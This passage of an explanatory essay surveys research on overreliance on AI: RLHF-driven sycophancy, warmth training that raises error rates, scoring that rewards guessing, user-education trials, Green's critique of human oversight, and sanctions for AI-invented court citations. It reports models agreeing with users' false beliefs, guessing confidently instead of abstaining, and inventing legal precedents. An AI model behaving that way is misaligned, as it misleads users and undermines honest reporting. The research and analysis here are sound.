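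*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then makes the model more agreeable. It proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing the model's agreement with users' views and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic about ratings. It argues that a rater's choice between two responses leaves out much of what the rater values but still reflects simple features such as agreement, so no number of comparisons will remove sycophancy. Even if this is right, developers could still add constraints or reward something other than human approval.

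Ratings can reward confidence too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined human preference datasets that developers use in training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. The public models they tested seldom expressed doubt, even when wrong. When the researchers told the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

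### What training for warmth does

Companies also train models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how this affects accuracy. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the result, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They compared each retrained model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

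The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London".

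Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their performance on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests might not notice the problem.

This is good evidence that a change of style can change a model's factual answers. It doesn't show that warmth and accuracy must conflict, because nothing in the training rewarded a model for correcting people kindly. A warm model gives its users more errors to accept, but the study had no human users, so it couldn't test whether they also accept a larger share of those errors.

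### Why models guess

Some errors come from the way developers score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its theory predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests of language models score that response as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

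Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions, and both can reliably answer 60. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. With no penalty for errors, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70, so a developer who trains for the highest score will end up with a model that guesses. The table shows how the scores change when wrong answers lose points.

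| Points lost per wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues therefore propose choosing a threshold *t*, setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), and stating both in the test instructions. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

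"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". It recommends that developers change these established tests, because a model that does well on a special test of honesty will still score lower on the others than a model that guesses.

Developers can also train models to say when they don't know an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models separately for correct answers and for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. Abstaining also has one advantage over hedging, because it gives the user no wrong answer to accept.

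### What developers measure

Developers have begun to publish tests of some of these behaviours. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations with people in distress. OpenAI has included tests of emotional reliance and mental health in its pre-release safety review since GPT-5.1.

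OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from long simulated conversations in which a program plays a user and tries to draw the model into bad responses. On emotional reliance, 3.9% of messages from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol violated company policy, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The company chose hard cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. It also reports that the share of factual errors fell by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. The document has no section on sycophancy.

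The emotional-reliance scores measure whether a model's text breaks OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that always follows those rules.

In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values. One example is a user who asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sends each one word for word. This is close to overreliance in the sense of delegating a decision one should make oneself.

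Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making something up. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

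The study also tested the explanation of how ratings produce sycophancy. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were rated much lower, often because the users said they regretted what they had done. People can't mark down errors they haven't noticed, so training directly on such ratings would reward those errors.

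But developers do not have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering responses, they should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew, but their frequency did not change. Unlike the users, the preference model apparently did not favour such responses, but it did not discourage them either.

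### Where a better model falls short

Users can still overrely on a calibrated model. If they accept all 100 answers that it gives with 90% confidence, they accept about ten errors. Its confidence lets them estimate how many answers are wrong, but they still have to find out which ones. A model also won't hedge when it is confident in a wrong answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models assigned a higher internal probability to the wrong answer than to the right one in roughly a quarter of pairs. A warning only works if people act on it, and Zhou and colleagues found that users relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not it expressed certainty.

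Defenders of the model-based approach can reply that they never promised to eliminate overreliance. A user who has time to check only ten answers out of 100 will catch more errors if the model flags the ten most doubtful ones. This works for answers to questions, but it would have helped Moltbook's founder less, because calibration applies to what a model states and the danger in that case came from what was missing.

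A model also lacks information about the user's situation. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer. In a pub quiz, the user will want to hear it. If the question concerns a drug dose, and a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90% and the model should abstain. The question may be worded identically in both cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the task and the users, which is partly why they want the threshold stated openly. A hospital could put a 90% threshold into its chatbot's instructions, and a model could ask the user what an answer is for. Workload is harder to handle this way, because even if a model were told that a doctor had only two minutes per case, it couldn't give the doctor more time.

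Like fixed disclaimers, hedges may lose their effect if a model attaches one to every answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a few participants suspected that the AI hedged to avoid blame or because its makers did not want it to give medical advice. The study covered a single session, so it didn't measure how people respond after a month of hedges. Developers could train models to hedge rarely, and only where the doubt is real. A more accurate model would then hedge less often, and users might take more notice when it did. This depends on developers accepting that honest doubt can make a product less attractive.

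Calibration has little to do with decisions that people should not delegate at all, such as a judge's choice of sentence. For those decisions, training can teach a model to ask whether the user wants a verdict, or to help them work out what they value before offering one. But the users in the Claude study had usually asked for a verdict, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else's judgement is not harmful in itself. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may be giving up the decision, or may want one more opinion after weeks of talking to friends, and the model often can't tell which from the conversation.

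## The case for educating users

People who favour education point out that users usually know what they need an answer for, even when the model can't tell, and that nobody else is present every time they use AI. A nurse may use her hospital's system at work, a free chatbot on the bus, and a model that her son has installed on a laptop at home. She can use her own judgement with all three, whereas the hospital can choose a carefully designed interface only for its own system, and no regulator inspects the laptop.

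The other argument for educating users is that it preserves their autonomy. A forced delay holds up every user, including those who would have checked anyway, and a model that abstains withholds answers that some users would rather evaluate themselves. Someone who has learnt when AI systems fail can decide which answers to check. Users can also learn what the systems do well, so education could in principle reduce underreliance as well as overreliance.

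### Four kinds of teaching

Many AI literacy courses explain how AI works, for example that a language model predicts text and can therefore invent a court case. This helps only if people then look for errors and can recognise them. Another approach is practice with feedback, in which learners judge a series of answers and find out after each one whether they judged it correctly. They gradually learn which signs go with mistakes.

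A course can also train people to monitor themselves, so that they notice when they have approved the last ten answers without reading them. Finally, people can keep doing some of their work without AI, so that they still have their own standard to compare its answers with. A translator who still translates a page a day unaided may notice an error that someone who only edits machine output would miss.

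A trial of one kind of teaching is weak evidence about other kinds, and its usefulness depends heavily on what it measures. A questionnaire can show that people know more about AI or trust it less, but not how they respond when it gives a wrong answer.

### Lessons about how AI works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 of them to read about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles meant for younger children, with correct recommendations from ChatGPT on four and wrong ones on the other four.

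Pupils who had read the lesson followed 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group. With so few pupils, this difference could easily be chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. They also followed fewer of the right recommendations (63.2% compared with 80.9%), a statistically significant difference. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, the lesson would reduce the share of recommendations they correctly follow or reject from about 77% to 62%.

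Thinking for longer did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on wrong recommendations rejected more of them, but the same was true of right recommendations. The lesson's readers did report learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. Judged by that questionnaire alone, the lesson would have seemed successful enough to recommend to schools.

They cite two earlier trials with better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short written warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute lesson reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it explained *when* to expect errors, whereas a general statement that AI makes mistakes doesn't show which answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that AI literacy programmes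 publish simple reports on how a model is likely to behave, since benchmark scores mean little to most people.

Simply telling people to be suspicious of AI does not seem to help. In experiments at Paderborn University, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI, and made the advice worse as the session went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

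People may learn a good deal about AI without learning what protects them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a trial in which some participants role-played the training of a language model. They scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for the control group, with the largest difference in data literacy. But the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them.

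### Practice at catching errors

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop that included much more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school learnt how language models produce text and why they fail, then worked in small groups. They predicted whether a given prompt would get a good answer from a chatbot, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

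The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for control pupils. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted good prompts (74.4% and 79.2%), so the workshop may have avoided the general wariness that appeared in Estonia, though the study was too small to establish this. Control pupils scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils did no worse when they rewrote good prompts, presumably because they had learnt what a prompt needs to contain. Their final scores were modestly higher than the control group's (11.4 and 10.3 out of 20).

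The comparison has weaknesses. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test, so those who took it may have been more diligent. The test also measured whether pupils noticed inadequate answers, which is not quite the same as noticing false ones. Clerc and colleagues did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources.

But the studies did measure behaviour, not just what pupils reported. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI changed little after the workshop. Neither those answers nor a questionnaire about monitoring one's own thinking predicted how pupils behaved or how well they did. In Estonia, pupils reported learning more but did not overrely on AI significantly less. Schools that judge their AI lessons by surveys could therefore keep ineffective lessons or drop effective ones.

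Feedback also changes how people use advice. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learnt the correct answer after each round, and within a few rounds they were adjusting their reliance to the model's accuracy. But they were not generally more likely to follow true advice than false advice, which suggests they had learnt how reliable the model was but not how to recognise a wrong answer. Knowing a model's reliability is valuable if the model is bad, but if it is right 95% of the time, people will learn to trust it and accept the remaining errors.

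In daily life, people seldom get prompt feedback on AI advice, and advice about money, diet or a career may take years to prove right or wrong, if it ever does. A teacher can provide that feedback by planting known errors in AI output, seeing whether learners notice them, and revealing each one straight afterwards. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they received feedback and payment, but the feedback continued throughout the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stayed as careful once it stopped.

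Using AI a lot does not replace such practice either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations were the most misleading kind for people without AI experience, who switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when shown them. For experienced people, bar charts were the most misleading (59.0%). Experienced people were also slightly less likely than inexperienced people to switch when they were wrong and the AI was right (47.1%, compared with 51.0%).

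### Judging one's own performance

People who think they are doing well have little reason to check AI answers more. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people in the United States solve 20 LSAT reasoning problems and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average they solved 13.0, compared with 9.5 in a large earlier sample without AI, but believed they had solved 16.5. Their confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers (77 out of 100) as for right ones (82). By their own descriptions, 59% relied heavily on the chatbot, copying in the questions without critically assessing its answers.

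Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. This is weak evidence that AI education backfires, mainly because nobody in the study received a lesson in AI. The correlation was also only 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant relation to overestimation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and those who overrated it may have overrated their scores too. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI, in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article by the Finnish computing institute HIIT.

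This is a good reason to train people to monitor themselves, but neither Fernandes and colleagues nor the trials above tested such training on its own. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that a course is unlikely to keep an office worker alert through an afternoon of mostly correct answers. The course might do better to teach people to check a few important answers thoroughly and to stop when they notice they are skimming.

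### Keeping the underlying skill

Someone who spots a wrong answer still has to find the right one. In Puppart and Aru's study, pupils rejected 69 wrong recommendations from ChatGPT, and each time had to choose from four other answers. They chose correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Being more suspicious of ChatGPT would have helped them very little, because most could not solve the puzzles themselves. At work they might have asked a colleague, but that colleague would have needed to know how to solve the puzzles.

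Skill in the subject seems to give people some protection against bad AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without any explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and the others 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly when they had no AI suggestion, so the tutors may have been better at resisting bad advice without being much better at the task. But the tutors were still wrong in most cases when the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, and the difference between the groups was again not significant when the AI gave only a written explanation.

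Using AI can erode people's own skills. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study in which 67 people judged over four weeks whether news-style headlines and images were genuine. AI assistance made them 21% more likely to be right, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had fallen by 15.3%. In a school experiment that Fernandes and colleagues cite, students who had used ChatGPT did 17% worse in exams than a control group. Researchers have reported a similar loss of skill among endoscopists. Pattie Maes of MIT warns in MIT News that people who delegate their thinking on a kind of problem will not get better at it.

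These results support regular unaided work because they show that skill can decline when people use AI. They don't show whether such practice would prevent the decline, or how much of it people would need. A student can decide to write every third essay without AI, but employees usually can't choose to work unaided when their targets assume that everyone uses it.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

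Critics of user education object that people can understand automation bias and still show it. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives them some support. Its 44 doctors, from several institutions in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. A randomly chosen half had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

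Doctors who saw the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors shown the errors also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore it.

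But the trial can't show that the training was useless, because every doctor received it and untrained doctors might have done worse. There was also no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that one group missed rather than harm from the bad advice. If the doctors with planted errors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have got the first diagnosis right in more than half of the flawed ones. No hospital should be satisfied with that accuracy, but it would mean the doctors were far from accepting the AI's advice blindly.

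Some errors in AI advice are especially hard to catch because they repeat the user's own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their value for survival and then received advice from an AI assistant. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was and the worse the person did in the end. Such advice looks like independent confirmation to the person who made the mistake. This complicates the usual recommendation to answer first and consult the AI afterwards. A course could teach people to answer first but not tell the AI their answer, a rule that is easy to remember and requires no technical knowledge.

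There is also little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Puppart and Aru tested theirs in the same session. Media literacy courses, which teach people to recognise misinformation, have a longer history, but Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin note in *Rhyme or reason* that information about their longer-term effects is limited. Lessons about AI may also go out of date. People once learnt to recognise generated pictures by the extra fingers, which newer models rarely draw. A habit such as opening the cited source should stay useful for longer than a list of typical mistakes, but people need practice to form it.

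### Who gets the blame

Teaching users to catch errors can make it easier for a company to blame them for the ones they miss, even when its model or interface encouraged those errors. Training is also harder for some people to attend. A salaried programmer can easily fit in a two-hour workshop, while a cleaner with two jobs may never have time for one. And some people are harmed by someone else's overreliance. Training the people whose private data Moltbook exposed would not have made them safer, because the founder was the one who needed to check the code.

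Defenders of education can answer that whether it works is a separate question from who is to blame. Driving lessons prevent accidents, but a carmaker is still liable for faulty brakes. EU law places the duty to support AI literacy on providers and deployers, not on users. This answers the objection in principle, but a company may prefer a cheap course to an expensive change to its product. When a developer finds that users keep accepting a certain kind of wrong answer and could fix the model at reasonable cost, it is hard to justify asking millions of people to learn to spot the error instead.

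The case for educating users is stronger when the developer can't fix the problem, for instance because only the user knows what is at stake. Practice with planted errors could also help show which mistakes users can learn to catch. If people still miss a certain kind of mistake after hours of practice with feedback, more teaching is unlikely to help, and blaming them for missing it would be unfair.

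## The case for changing organisations and their duties

People who want to change organisations start from the employer's control over how staff work with AI. A nurse who has learnt which AI answers to check still needs time to check them, and her employer decides how much time she gets. An employer also sets the workload and targets, decides whether staff may overrule an AI system, and chooses whom to discipline when something goes wrong. It can also decide not to use AI for a task. Georgetown University's CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats organisations as a separate influence on automation bias, alongside users and technical design.

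Suppose a benefits officer works eight hours a day. A claim takes her five minutes if she accepts the AI system's recommendation, and another 15 if she checks it. With a target of 60 claims a day, she has time to check 12, or one in five. If her manager raises the target to 80, she can check only five, or one in 16. Her skill, her attitude to AI and the software have not changed, but she will now accept many more wrong recommendations.

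Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to routinely accept AI output. In Spatola's own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. A manager who measures only speed would see an improvement while staff became less able to catch mistakes.

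Some public agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the algorithm, even when it is wrong.

### Green's objections to human oversight

The most developed argument for changing organisations concerns governments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. These are 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on controversial risk assessment tools. Such a tool might predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a judge then decides how to use the prediction.

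Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that the overseer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all relevant information.

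Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. A ban on solely automated decisions no longer applies once an official clicks to approve each one. Giving officials real discretion does not reliably help either. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States did overrule their algorithms, but often to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. On meaningful involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

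Green mentions a more successful case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A judge's override is also harder to mark as right or wrong than a diagnosis, because the judge may be weighing factors the algorithm ignores. But those factors don't readily explain why defendants of different races with the same score fared differently.

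The second flaw follows from the first. If the public believes that an official will catch the errors, an agency can adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider scores from a tool called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required the scores to come with a list of known concerns and told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

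Green finds this contradictory. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to use it. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court could answer that a score might tip a few borderline cases without dictating the rest. But that would defend letting scores influence sentences, and the court defended this sentence by saying that the score had made no difference.

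An arrest in Detroit shows how an agency can also shift the blame. Police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use the system in a largely Black city although it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

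A police force might reply that one good lead in 25 is useful if detectives investigate every match properly, but safety would then depend on the investigation, which is the step that failed. Green would go further and ban police facial recognition, partly because greater accuracy would not remove the objection to mass surveillance.

### Justifying an algorithm before using it

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and then obtain public approval. The justification begins with "red lines", uses that are unacceptable however well the algorithm works. If the use crosses none of them, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy, whether or not people trust it, if rigorous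 tests have shown it to be accurate and fair at this particular task and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The agency must provide stronger proof when an error could do more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
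| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green would therefore let an algorithm decide when the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is good, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that when an AI outperforms people, involving them tends to lower performance. Sentencing, by contrast, requires a judge to balance conflicting aims in each case, so even an accurate prediction would be at most an aid.

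Green says that when people will work with an algorithm, agencies should test the two together, not just the algorithm. An agency would first run laboratory experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners such as judges or social workers. It could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that people decide better with it and can oversee it as planned. It would then keep monitoring how people use the tool, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies Green surveyed required testing people and algorithm together before use. Such a rule would have required Detroit police to find out beforehand whether detectives could tell a right match from a wrong one.

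In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to accept it. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must explain a proposed surveillance technology at a public meeting before the City Council votes on it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, and explains how the final version responds to them.

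Green concedes better design may improve human oversight, and he considers cognitive forcing and operator training worth testing. He doubts these measures will be enough, for three reasons. First, people would still have to check a system that an agency adopted because it predicts better than they do, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Second, nobody has defined successful oversight, since officials are supposed to apply rules consistently and also make exceptions. Third, even perfect oversight would only correct an algorithm's mistakes, and some uses would be unjust even if the algorithm made none.

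The last reason is the strongest argument for institutional responses, because no interface can settle whether police should scan faces in a crowd. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an overseer who predicts less well than the algorithm may still have information it lacks. The staff in Allegheny County evidently caught something it missed.

The proposal also has drawbacks. When the evidence is missing, people keep deciding by themselves, and they make mistakes too. Green cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than officials. If a tool is better than the current procedure, every month of review leaves some people with worse decisions. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a review would stop a bad tool, and Green has no data on that because no jurisdiction had adopted the full procedure.

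It also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A tool like COMPAS does one job, and an agency can test people doing that job with it. Staff may use a general chatbot both to draft letters and to assess claims, and its developer may replace the model a month later, so an agency would have to approve particular uses and repeat the tests after major updates. It would also have to account for staff who use a chatbot on their own phones regardless of its decision. Private companies have no electorate to consult, but a board could require the same written justification from a department that wants to buy an AI system.

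### People who absorb the blame

The detective in Detroit is close to what Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The design of the controls kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing, so at one point one was pushing forward while the other was pulling back. The official investigation listed several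 causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A CNN article mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash. But investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

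Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, or that they always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer, partly because investigators had traced the fault to the software before the press reported it. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But her account suggests why an organisation might keep a human overseer who never catches an error. The overseer is still useful as someone to blame, so the organisation has little reason to check whether the oversight works. Proponents of institutional duties want to remove that advantage by making the organisation answer for the whole arrangement.

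### Whether accountability makes people check

If organisations take more of the blame, individuals might become less careful. This worry assumes that people check more when they expect to answer for the result, and experiments on accountability test that assumption.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found some evidence that accountability reduces overreliance. Their participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who had to identify enemies in a combat simulation. Students made more mistakes with an aid that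 was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but not when they were accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

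One explanation for the difference is that students in an experiment have little at stake until someone holds them accountable, whereas pilots always have a lot at stake. If so, threatening doctors or lawyers with further consequences may achieve little, while a temporary worker who approves AI output all day might become more careful if someone reviewed the results. What people are accountable for should also matter, since a benefits officer who must explain every missed target but never a wrong decision has a strong reason not to check the AI's output.

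### Invented precedents in court

Lawyers offer a test outside the laboratory, because they have the authority and usually the time to check an AI system's output, and courts punish those who don't. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, heard in New York, in which lawyers cited the six invented precedents mentioned at the beginning. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and a colleague signed the brief. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

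The case received worldwide publicity, but others followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It listed roughly 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Some courts have turned to harsher penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not deterring others. In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a case from Tennessee.

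The count of known incidents could be growing even if sanctions work because, like the count of flaws in AI-written code, it also depends on how much people use AI and how many of the errors come to light. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% of them contain an invented case, and courts notice a quarter of those, which makes 50 known incidents. If lawyers later file 100,000 such briefs, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice half, there will be 500. Known incidents will have risen tenfold even though the share of briefs with an invented case has halved.

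All of these quantities have probably changed since 2023. Many more lawyers use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have learnt to look for invented cases. The models have changed too, so even a fall in the rate of invented cases would not prove that sanctions had made lawyers more careful. A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of briefs from courts that punish offenders severely and from courts that don't.

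Fines alone would probably still have a limited effect. In the first year of the example above, a lawyer who doesn't check has a 0.5% chance of filing an invented case and getting caught, so a $5,000 fine costs $25 on average. If checking takes half an hour, and the lawyer could otherwise bill $150 for that time, the fine alone would have to reach $30,000 to make checking worthwhile. Losing clients or a licence is a greater threat, but many people in the database represented themselves and had no licence to lose. A lawyer who believes that a chatbot works like a search engine also won't expect a sanction, because he doesn't know there is anything to check.

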